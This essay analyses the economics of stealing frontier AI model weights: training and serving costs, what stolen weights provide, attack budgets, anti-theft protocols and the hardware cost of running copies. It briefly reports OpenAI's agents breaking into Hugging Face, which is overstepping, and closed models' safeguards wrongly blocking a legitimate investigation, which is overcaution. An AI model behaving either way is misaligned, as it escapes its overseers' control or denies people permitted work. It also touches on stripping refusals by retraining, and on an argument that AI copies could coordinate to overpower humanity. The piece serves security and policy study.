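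The rest of the money goes on finding out what to train. Before a developer commits months of chip time to a final run, it tries ideas on small models, checks whether the gains hold on larger ones, generates synthetic text and trains models that it never releases. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to test and can't copy the answer from anyone. Experiments also waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so they account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

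Development spending can rise while the final training run shrinks. OpenAI's spending on R&D computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation than the one for GPT-4.5.

So "the training cost" that a thief avoids could mean $500 million or $5 billion for the same company in the same year, and how much a thief actually saves depends on who it is. A rival that already knows how to build the model, and lacks only the chip time, saves the cost of the final run. A rival that would have had to discover the method itself also saves much of the cost of experimentation, though a year's experiments shouldn't all be counted toward one model, since their results carry over to the next. Stolen weights don't come with the lessons of the failed experiments, which limits what a thief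 can build on the weights. A criminal gang saves neither sum, since it could never have trained such a model.

The relevant figure for the first two is the replacement cost, meaning what it would cost today to get an equally capable model by other means. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can skip many experiments by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying a leading model's behaviour or training on its outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. If following is cheap, the developer was already losing the lead it gained from its experiments, even without theft, and the weights are worth less to a thief than the developer paid for them. There is still little evidence on how cheap following is. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

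### The argument for equal spending

Development and serving cost similar amounts, though one could easily have cost a hundred times the other. Ege Erdil offered an explanation in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024). He started from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens. By the $3D$ formula, that takes as much compute as running the model over 30 trillion tokens, which is close to a year's output.

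Erdil's explanation is that a developer can trade training computation for inference computation. For instance, it can train a smaller model on more text, which takes more computation in training but less for each answer. It can also use less computation in training and have the model attempt each problem many times, keeping the best attempt. As a rule of thumb, a developer that uses ten times more computation in training needs about a tenth of the inference computation for the same performance.

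Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training and this cuts inference computation to a tenth, it uses 10 units for each. The total falls from 101 to 20, and users notice no difference. As long as one amount is much larger than the other, the developer can lower the total by reducing the larger and increasing the smaller.

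The exchange rate need not be one to one. Let a $10^{\beta}$-fold increase in training computation $T$ allow a $10^{\alpha}$-fold cut in inference computation $I$. Moving a small distance $t$ along this trade-off changes the total to

$$10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I.$$

If the developer has already found the cheapest mix, a tiny move in either direction saves nothing, so the derivative at $t = 0$ is zero. This gives $\beta T = \alpha I$, or

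$$\frac{T}{I} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If a tenfold increase in training cuts inference a hundredfold, then $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and training should get two thirds of the total. A developer who splits 300 units equally can lower the total to 283 by raising training by a factor of $10^{0.1}$ and cutting inference by a factor of $10^{0.2}$. If the developer already spends 200 on training and 100 on inference, the same change raises the total to 315. The best split would give one side ten times as much as the other only if $\alpha$ were ten times $\beta$ or the reverse, and Erdil found no evidence of a ratio that extreme. The techniques he lists give values of $T/I$ between about 0.6 and 2, if their full ranges are taken at face value.

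The accounts fit this prediction only loosely. Counting all development computing as training gives a ratio of 2.8 for OpenAI in 2024 and 2.5 for Anthropic in early 2026, both above the range. Counting only final runs gives 0.28 for OpenAI, well below it. The argument is about computation that makes a given model better or cheaper to run. Final runs clearly count, as do experiments that find ways to lower the cost of inference. Including some of the experiments would put the ratio within the range, but nobody outside the companies can say how many to include. The prediction is also so broad that few plausible accounts would refute it.

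Growth is another reason for a mismatch. Erdil assumed that developers can foresee demand. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and the models it trains in one half-year will mostly serve customers in the next. With revenue growing 14-fold in a year, training costs that are high relative to this year's serving costs could be low relative to next year's. Erdil also warned that the trade-off might reach a limit, since a developer can shrink a model only so far before its quality suffers.

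Where the trade-off does hold, it favours the thief, because a model made cheaper to run for the developer's customers is also cheaper for the thief to run. Suppose the thief needs a thousandth of the developer's inference. If the developer spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference, the thief pays 0.1 to run the model, and the training cost is 10 times that. If the developer instead spends 10 on each, the thief pays 0.01, and the training cost is 1,000 times that.

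### From company totals to one model

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell several models of different sizes, and a thief would usually want the most capable one. That model probably costs more per token to run than the company's average, but company-wide totals don't show how much more. They also don't pair the cost of training a model with the cost of running that same model, because a half-year's spending combines running existing models with training later ones.

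Epoch AI (2026) came closer to accounts for a single model by looking at August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. It put OpenAI's revenue in those months at $6 billion and its inference costs at $4 billion. These figures still cover every model that OpenAI sold alongside GPT-5, and the $4 billion is a share of an estimate for the year, which Epoch divided up in proportion to revenue. Even so, five months of inference probably cost several times as much as GPT-5's final training run. That run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, for which the highest estimates were $1.2 billion.

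Premise A, that training costs vastly more than running, is therefore false for a whole service if "training" means the final run. If it includes all of development, training costs only two or three times as much as running.

The premise still holds for a thief who needs little inference. If the thief used a thousandth as many tokens as Anthropic's paying customers, at the same cost per token, the 2.5 to 1 ratio would become 2,500 to 1. It would still be about 250 to 1 if we counted only final training runs and assumed that they take a tenth of Anthropic's development computing, as they did at OpenAI.

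## What stolen weights give a thief, and what they leave out

Premise B, that a thief who steals the weights gets what the developer paid for in training, is close to true if the thief wants to use the model, but much less true if the thief wants to sell access to it or build a better one.

### Four values of the same file

Estimates of what stolen weights are worth usually start from what they cost to make. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, describes weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering. But a file can be worth far more or far less than its maker spent on it, and people use at least four different sums as its value:

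- The sunk cost is what the developer spent to make the weights.
- The replacement cost is the price of getting an equally capable model some other way.
- The sale price is what a buyer would pay the thief.
- The use value is what someone can gain, or how much harm they can do, by running the model.

Suppose a criminal had stolen DeepSeek-V3's weights in December 2024, days before DeepSeek published them, and used them for a fraud that took a billion tokens and brought in $1 million. At DeepSeek's own running cost of about $0.20 per million tokens, the computing would have cost $200. But Meta had already published Llama 3.1 405B, which the criminal could have downloaded for free. Llama uses 405 billion weights for each token and V3 uses 37 billion, so Llama needs about 11 times as many operations. If Llama was also good enough for the fraud, and costs rise in proportion to operations, the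 computing would have cost about $2,200.

| Value of V3's weights | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sunk cost (final training run only) | $5.6 million |
| Replacement cost (the extra cost of running Llama 3.1) | about $2,000 |
| Sale price, to a buyer planning the same fraud | at most $2,000, and nothing once DeepSeek publishes |
| Use value | $1 million |

The criminal made $1 million with a file that cost $5.6 million to produce, but stealing it added only $2,000, because Llama would have done the same job. A sensible buyer pays no more than the lower of the file's use value and its replacement cost, regardless of the sunk cost.

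The file would have been worth much more to a bigger user. DeepSeek's service computed 434 billion tokens a day. On the same assumptions, a service of that size would have saved about $870,000 a day by running V3 instead of Llama 3.1.

Even the sunk cost depends on what you count. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the know-how behind AI models, cites an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. That is about 90 times the cost of V3's final training run, though the hardware also served other projects.

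No freely available model matches the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their development cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that they are, on average, more capable than open-weight models. Their replacement cost is therefore higher, but usually still lower than their sunk cost.

A rival developer could train its own equivalent model, and doing so gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months in language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell to roughly a third each year. If that pace continues, a rival could match a model that cost $500 million to train a year later for about $170 million.

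A rival could also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a better one. American developers and officials worry that distillation is giving developers in China and Russia similar capabilities at a fraction of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Developers can try to detect customers who collect outputs in bulk, but foreign buyers have also been buying logs of other people's conversations with the models. China rejects the accusations. The models suspected of being made this way were not quite as good as the American ones, so stolen weights would still give a rival whatever distillation had failed to copy.

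A criminal's cheapest substitute for stolen weights may be somebody else's account. Google's threat researchers found underground markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. The most expensive personal subscriptions cost $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring one down to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer closes the account. A criminal with this option would need the weights only for jobs that the model refuses, that the developer would notice too soon, or that need more computing than an account allows.

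### What comes with the weights

| | Does the thief get it with the weights? | How the thief could get the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Yes | |
| Architecture | Mostly | Work it out, or steal the code too |
| Freedom from the developer's monitoring | Yes | |
| Freedom from the model's refusals | Not at once | Retrain the model briefly |
| Training data | No, except what the model memorized | Collect or buy data |
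| Training methods | Very little | Read published research, hire people |
| Serving software | No | Adapt free software |
| Agent tools | No | Write them or adapt free ones |
| Chips and electricity | No | Buy, rent or steal computing |
| Staff | No | Hire |
| The developer's next model | No | Steal again |

A stolen model performs as well as the original as soon as the thief gets it running. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "immediate, deployable capability".

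The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A thief can remove a model's refusals with a small amount of training, but that training can't supply knowledge the developer kept out of the training data, so the thief would have to find it elsewhere.

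Removing refusals can make a model more useful even for lawful work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude, but the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. CBS reports that the company used open-weight models to help investigate instead.

How much of the architecture a thief gets is less clear. A weight file usually stores its numbers in named arrays, which show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. In V3's case, the arrays would show that a layer has 256 experts, but not that each token goes to eight of them. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, one commenter guessed that getting an unknown model to work from a list of named arrays could take anywhere from many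 months of one person's work for a conventional design to millions of person-years for one full of unpublished ideas. The commenter recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

These are offhand guesses, and the same commenter thought the problem would rarely arise, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach some of the code. This fits RAND's view that the architecture is harder to protect than the weights. The weights are useless without the architecture, but the architecture is probably the easiest of the missing pieces to obtain.

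### What stays with the developer

Most of what the thief lacks is know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide by the stage at which developers use it. The first kind covers designing the model, choosing the data and doing the main training. The second covers later training, which can bring large improvements at low cost. The third covers running the model more cheaply or getting better answers from it.

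One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Someone who stole this technique before researchers published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. A thief who steals weights gets one good model but learns little about how to make the next. The study therefore judges that some techniques are, in certain respects, worth more than any single model, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. A gang has none of these, so it would rather have the weights.

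Serving software matters most to a thief who wants to run the model at large scale. An outside team matched DeepSeek's serving speeds for V3, but DeepSeek had published a description of how its serving system worked. A thief who takes only the weights of a closed model has no such description. The thief could still run the model, since free programs can serve most conventional designs, but each token might cost several times what it costs the developer.

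To do more than answer questions, a model also needs agent tools, which are programs that let it run commands, read files, search the web and keep notes during a long task. These tools can leak separately from the weights. In March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The leak did not include the model. Someone who stole only the weights would lack the tools, which is a less serious problem than lacking the model because agent tools are ordinary software that a few programmers can write.

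### Nevo and Banerjee on the missing pieces

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo calls what stolen weights leave out "fairly small potatoes". Training alone cost about $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, far more than a thief would pay a few engineers working with free software.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that thieves could make money by selling access to a stolen model. They would have fewer chips than the developer and lack its economies of scale, so they couldn't match its prices. If they stole an unreleased model, the developer could release it and undercut them. A public service would also expose the thieves. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service to see whether it reacts.

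*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, takes the opposite view. It claims that a competitor could serve stolen weights at negligible marginal cost and so eliminate the developer's competitive advantage. The marginal cost is not negligible for a large service, since Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on serving its customers.

But Banerjee's argument depends on how much more the thief pays per token. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, inference cost OpenAI about two thirds of its revenue. A pirate service with the same cost per token and no research to pay for could charge a third less than OpenAI and still break even. If its cost per token were 50% higher, it would break even only at OpenAI's full prices. OpenAI could then undercut it for a while, since OpenAI's training costs are already sunk. So Banerjee is probably right where thief and developer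 compete for the same customers. A thief with enough chips could do better in a country where the developer doesn't sell access and so can't undercut it.

Banerjee also thinks that weights reveal little about how to do AI research beyond the model's architecture. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief could get the company's secrets by asking the model. A reader replied that developers probably don't train on such documents, and that the weights might reveal some of the other training data. Neither offers evidence, but Banerjee seems to be right that the thief usually learns how the model is built but not how the developer trained it.

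He guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, then gives reasons to doubt even that. The buyer would be no better able than the thief to sell access or learn from the weights, and might find an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the stolen one. He expects unreleased models to be worth more, particularly if they speed up AI research.

Banerjee and Nevo agree more than it first appears. Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the things a thief could do after removing the safeguards, and Nevo worries most about this kind of misuse. A thief doesn't need to be able to turn a profit or train a successor to misuse the weights in these ways.

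Nevo and Banerjee differ on what a state gains in a long technological contest. Nevo speaks of a gain of years, as does *AI Security Priorities*. Banerjee would expect far less if the country could download a model almost as good. The disagreement is about replacement cost, so the sunk cost that Nevo cites can't settle it. Stolen weights could gain a country three years in capability if it was three years behind and had no good substitute, but only three months if it was three months behind. Either way, it would fall behind again unless it could make its own improvements, which takes know-how that the weights leave out. Nevo co-wrote the 2026 RAND study that rates some of that know-how above any single model, so he and Banerjee are now fairly close on this point.

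### When a thief gets only part of a model

Premise B assumes that the thief gets a complete, working file. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, studied what happens if a thief gets all the pieces of a model but the pieces don't match. They want strangers to be able to train and run a large model together over the internet without anyone being able to steal it. Each participant holds only one block of layers, but someone could collect the blocks one at a time.

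Their defence is to keep changing the blocks in ways that cancel out. Suppose one block ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix $V$ (a grid of weights), and the next block begins by multiplying the result by $U$. The system picks a random matrix $T$ that has an inverse, replaces $V$ with $VT$ and replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$. The model's output stays the same, because

$$VT \cdot T^{-1}U = VU.$$

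Suppose the matrices are single numbers, $V = 3$ and $U = 2$, so the two blocks together multiply by 6. On Monday the system picks $T = 5$, which changes the blocks to 15 and 0.4. On Tuesday it picks $T = 2$, which changes them to 30 and 0.2. The product is 6 on both days, but a thief who copies the first block on Monday and the second on Tuesday gets 15 and 0.2, whose product is 3. In the main test model, $T$ is a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, and the system discards it after use, so the thief can't guess the correction.

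Long and colleagues tested whether a thief could repair such a model by training it further. They took versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, changed them in this way and combined layers from different times. They then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The mismatched models scored above 60,000, about as badly as a model with random weights. Training them to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach it from scratch.

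Even with every layer, the thief in this experiment saves at most 40% of the training. If the result carried over to a model with a $500 million training run, the repair would cost at least $300 million. No gang could pay that. A state might, but it would also need the training chips, data and expertise that a thief hopes to avoid needing by stealing the weights.

The 60% may not hold for other thefts. The models were small, the test ran on a single machine, and the target was a perplexity score on ordinary web text, which is much easier to reach than the full abilities of a frontier model. Most importantly, the researchers had scrambled the layers on purpose. If a thief copies nine tenths of an ordinary model before someone cuts the connection, those nine tenths still match each other, and filling the gap might take far less training. The experiment didn't test this. It does show that stolen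 weights can lose their value even when the thief has all the pieces, and that the protection adds little overhead. Changing the blocks every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3% and took about 10% more chip memory.

### What a theft costs

Stealing weights also costs money, which the thief has to compare with what the weights are worth. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND defined five categories of attack based on the people, time and money behind each.

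| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who can typically do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited training | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
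| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The budgets describe kinds of attackers and are not estimates of the price of stealing a particular model. They cover a single operation and leave out the tools and networks the attacker already has. RAND notes that a state that has built these up over decades pays much less for one more attack than the full cost of developing them. The most capable states can run more than 100 fourth-category operations a year.

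For a state that would otherwise pay $500 million for a training run, a $10 million operation is worth trying if it has more than a 2% chance of success. If distillation could produce an equally good model for $50 million, the chance would have to be above 20%. A $1 billion operation would cost twice as much as the training run, so it makes sense only if the state can't train such a model however much it spends, or wants it for a reason other than saving money. A gang wouldn't otherwise pay for a training run, so it has to recover its $1 million by using the weights or selling them. If it sold them for Banerjee's $100 million, it would get back a hundred times its outlay, but he expects only countries racing to build the most advanced AI to be interested.

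The chance of success depends on the developer's security. RAND defines five security levels to match the five categories of attacker. A company at level 3 can probably stop a criminal group or an insider but not a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. As evidence of weak basic security, it cites an incident in April 2026, when an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group got to use the model, which is much less than having its weights.

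In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It hopes to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 safety policy recommends stronger protection for the industry as a whole, namely RAND's security level 4, which would probably stop most ordinary operations by states.

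The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is some evidence that the defences work against criminal groups, or that the weights aren't yet worth the trouble to them, since a gang would probably reveal a theft by using or selling the weights. It is weaker evidence about states. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

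## What it costs to run a stolen model

A thief with a complete copy of the weights still needs machines to run them. Premise C is that the thief can afford those machines, and for a small number of copies this is true of nearly anyone able to steal the weights. Four AI chips can hold a model with a trillion weights and run 64 copies of it at once, and in mid-2026 a small customer could rent four such chips for $10 to $31 an hour. Running a million copies would cost well over a billion dollars a year.

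Developers keep the sizes of the best closed models secret, so the calculation needs a stand-in. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, is suitable because its weights are public and several organisations have measured how fast it runs. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token.

### Fitting the model into memory

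A chip calculates quickly only with numbers in its own memory, so the thief needs enough chips to hold all the weights at once:

$$\text{memory for weights} = \text{number of weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}.$$

Software can shrink a file of 16-bit (two-byte) weights by rounding them. A 4-bit version replaces each weight with the nearest of the 16 values that four bits can represent, and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights to limit the error. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, has 180 gigabytes of memory.

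| Precision | Memory for a trillion weights | B200 chips needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 12 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 6 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 3 |

Moonshot publishes K2.6 in a 4-bit version. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, gives the file size as 594 gigabytes and the chip memory needed as about 640, presumably because parts of the model stay at higher precision. Three B200s have too little memory, but four have 720 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* describes tests on this set-up, which is half of a standard eight-chip machine.

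Rounding seems to reduce quality only slightly. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its documentation includes a page on a 675-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. According to that page, *Mistral Large 3*, the 4-bit version performs about as well as the 8-bit one, though its performance drops in contexts above 64,000 tokens. Rounding also greatly reduces the hardware needed. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the same model needs more than one machine at 16 bits but fits on a single machine with older H100 or A100 chips at 4 bits.

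K2.6 uses only 32 billion weights per token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory it needs, because the next token may need any of the experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which calculates with 13 billion weights per token but has to keep all 47 billion loaded. A mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheap to run for what it can do, but the operator must first pay for enough memory to hold all of it.

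The chips also need working memory, because the computer keeps some numbers for each earlier token in the context so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the size of this store. For a model with K2.6's type of attention it amounts to

$$\text{layers} \times \text{numbers kept per layer} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens of context} \times \text{copies}.$$

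K2.6 has 61 layers and uses the same compressed attention as DeepSeek-V3. If it also keeps 512 numbers per layer, as V3 does, each token of context takes $61 \times 512 \times 2$, or about 62,000 bytes. A copy working on 9,216 tokens then needs 0.58 gigabytes, and a copy using the full context of 262,144 tokens needs 16.4. The four chips have about 80 gigabytes left after loading the model, which is enough for 138 copies with the short context but only four with the long one. (Both figures are upper limits, since they assume the chips divide the working memory without keeping duplicates.)

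Storing the working memory at 8 bits doubles the number of copies that fit. The set-up in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* does this and moves the overflow into more than a terabyte of ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper but slower. Both methods can save a thief money, but long jobs, such as working through a large codebase, still leave room for far fewer copies than short ones.

### Renting or buying the chips

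Rents for the same chip vary more than fourfold. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* listed $1.73 an hour per chip at the rates of the largest cloud companies, $2.07 at smaller specialist ones and $2.60 at retail. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) gives $7.80, the average of four companies' on-demand prices in July. On-demand customers can leave at any time, while the lower rates probably assume a longer commitment. A thief who wants chips for a few days without a contract should expect to pay about $7.80.

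At that price, four chips cost $31.20 an hour, or about $5,200 for a week. At the retail rate of $2.60 per chip-hour, they cost $10.40 an hour, or about $91,000 a year.

Buying a machine is cheaper than renting one for long use. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis put the total cost of owning a B200 chip at $1.95 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip machine would cost about $547,000 over four years, including the purchase price, electricity and upkeep. Renting the same machine on demand costs that much in a single year. But SemiAnalysis modeled cloud companies' costs, and a thief buying one machine would probably pay more.

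K2.6 can also run on other hardware. Signal65 found that it produced 1.42 times as many tokens per dollar on a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, which was slower but rented for $4.71 an hour. Older Nvidia chips cost more per token even though they rent for less. The H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and SemiAnalysis calculated that K2.6 cost $0.413 per million tokens on H200s, against $0.140 on B200s at the same speed per user. Much cheaper machines can hold the model but run it very slowly. The *deploy guidance* for K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, describes a machine with eight of Nvidia's less powerful L20 chips that does part of the work on ordinary processors. The machine generated about 25 tokens per second while handling 48 requests.

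The same guidance also covers retraining, which a thief would do to remove a model's refusals. Two consumer graphics cards, in a computer with two terabytes of ordinary memory, trained a small set of add-on weights for K2.5 at about 45 tokens per second. That is 3.8 million tokens a day, so a small retraining job wouldn't need data-centre chips.

A closed model may be larger than K2.6. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At 4 bits, those weights would take up 1,400 of the 1,440 gigabytes of memory on an eight-chip B200 machine. That leaves too little working memory, so a thief would probably need two machines. A model with ten trillion weights would need four machines, which would cost $250 an hour at the on-demand price, or about $42,000 a week. A thief who could pay for a serious hacking operation could probably also pay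 for a week of computing.

### Sharing the chips among many copies

Once the model is loaded, the same four chips can run one copy or dozens. SemiAnalysis tested K2.6 with requests of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. In the table, each simultaneous request counts as one copy, and the costs are based on the two rents a small customer might pay.

| Copies at once on four B200s | Tokens per second written by each copy | Cost per million tokens at $2.60 an hour | Cost per copy per year at $2.60 an hour | Cost per copy per year at $7.80 an hour |
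|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111 | $0.76 | $22,800 | $68,300 |
| 8 | 91 | $0.47 | $11,400 | $34,200 |
| 16 | 67 | $0.31 | $5,700 | $17,100 |
| 32 | 47 | $0.23 | $2,800 | $8,500 |
| 64 | 32 | $0.19 | $1,400 | $4,300 |

The cost per million tokens includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. With 64 copies instead of four, each copy costs a sixteenth as much and runs about 3.5 times slower, so the cost per token falls to a quarter. Even at the slowest speed, a copy writes about 24 words a second.

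Lambda, a company that rents out AI machines, ran K2.6 on a B200 machine and generated 1,408 tokens per second with 32 requests at once. SemiAnalysis' figures imply 1,423 tokens per second for the same number of requests, using only four chips. If Lambda's test used all eight chips in the machine, it was about half as efficient per chip, and a thief without specialist engineers might do no better.

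Sharing saves money because the chips can use each weight they fetch from memory for many requests, as in DeepSeek's service. Erdil's model shows how far the saving goes. Suppose a model has $N$ weights of $p$ bytes each, and a chip can read $B$ bytes per second from memory and do $C$ operations per second. To write one token for each of $b$ requests, the chip needs

$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{B}, \; \frac{2Nb}{C}\right) \text{ seconds}.$$

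The first term is the time to read the weights, which is the same for any number of requests. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with each request. As long as reading takes longer, another request adds almost nothing to the time. The two terms are equal when

$$b = \frac{pC}{2B}.$$

A B200 reads 8 trillion bytes and does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. At half a byte per weight and two operations per weight for each token, reading the weights takes as long as computing with them when the chip serves 281 requests at once. Beyond that, adding requests makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

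The calculation so far assumes that the model uses all its weights for each token, but K2.6 sends each token to only 8 of its 385 experts. If the choice of experts is random, Erdil's formula for the share of experts the chips read in a batch of $b$ requests is $1 - (1 - 8/385)^b$. That gives 2% for one request, 8% for four and 74% for 64. Serving four requests together is hardly cheaper per token than serving one, because the chips read almost four times as many weights. Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, extra requests cost very little until the batch reaches about 8,800, where K2.6's arithmetic takes as long as reading all its weights. In practice the best batch is smaller, because the chips also have to exchange results, which takes longer as the batch grows.

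Only a big service handles thousands of requests at once. In a July 2026 comparison by SemiAnalysis, K2.6 cost $0.040 per million tokens on B200s with about 736 simultaneous requests and $0.292 with about nine. SemiAnalysis warns that some of its set-ups divide the cost over only part of the chips, so the true gap may be less than sevenfold. A small operator also pays more to rent each chip, up to 4.5 times as much. If both disadvantages apply in full, a thief pays about 30 times as much per token as a large developer.

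However, a single thief can fill a batch by splitting a job into parts that run at the same time. A gang that wants to search 64 programs for security flaws can search them all at once and pay the lowest price in the table. Small thieves pay more mainly when their work has to happen one step after another, and they then need so few tokens that they can probably afford the higher price.

### Turning a training cluster into copies

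Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model as soon as training ends. The cost per copy doesn't reflect this advantage.

Holden Karnofsky worked out how many copies this might mean in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that the first AI system able to do any intellectual task a person can do would take $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. Both figures draw on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computation such a system might need. Dividing one by the other gives

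$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 317 \text{ million years}.$$

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through their numbers and resources if they coordinated against it.

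Karnofsky's calculation is for a hypothetical system and uses $10^{30}$ operations, about 300,000 times what DeepSeek used to train V3. V3's training bill would have paid to run only about 16,000 copies of it for a year.

Ord cites a lower estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that the chips used to train a model could run "millions" of copies. Amodei repeats the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he ties it to the size of the clusters developers are expected to have by about 2027 and describes each copy as working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

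We can check this claim against real clusters. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained its newest model on 3,800 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the B200. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 49 billion for each token. If it ran as efficiently as K2.6, allowing for the extra arithmetic, those chips could run about 40,000 copies at 32 tokens per second. With 100,000 B200s, a developer could run 1.6 million copies of K2.6 at that speed, but only 100,000 at 111 tokens per second. Running millions of copies is therefore plausible on a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, provided the model isn't much bigger than K2.6 or the copies can be slow.

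A thief can't run that many copies, because stealing the weights doesn't provide the cluster. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman draws the same contrast between software, which anyone who has it can copy freely, and hardware, which someone has to pay for. To run Karnofsky's 317 million copies at the same time, a thief would need at least 3.5 million B200s doing 4-bit arithmetic at their maximum speed. Renting them at $2.60 an hour each would cost about $80 billion a year, if that many were available. Running a million copies of K2.6 would take 62,500 chips and cost $1.4 billion a year. A thief with $1 million a year to spend could run about 700 copies of K2.6.

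### Why the ratio of copies follows the ratio of computing power

Let the developer have inference computing power $C_D$ and the thief $C_T$, and let each copy take up an amount $k_D$ on the developer's machines and $k_T$ on the thief's. The number of copies each can run is $n = C/k$, so

$$\frac{n_D}{n_T} = \frac{C_D}{C_T} \times \frac{k_T}{k_D}.$$

If both run the same model at the same speed and with similar efficiency, $k_T = k_D$ and the last fraction is 1, so the ratio of copies equals the ratio of computing power. This is why the developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example could still run 1,000 times as many copies as the gang with 100. A new technique that let both run twice as many copies per chip wouldn't change that ratio.

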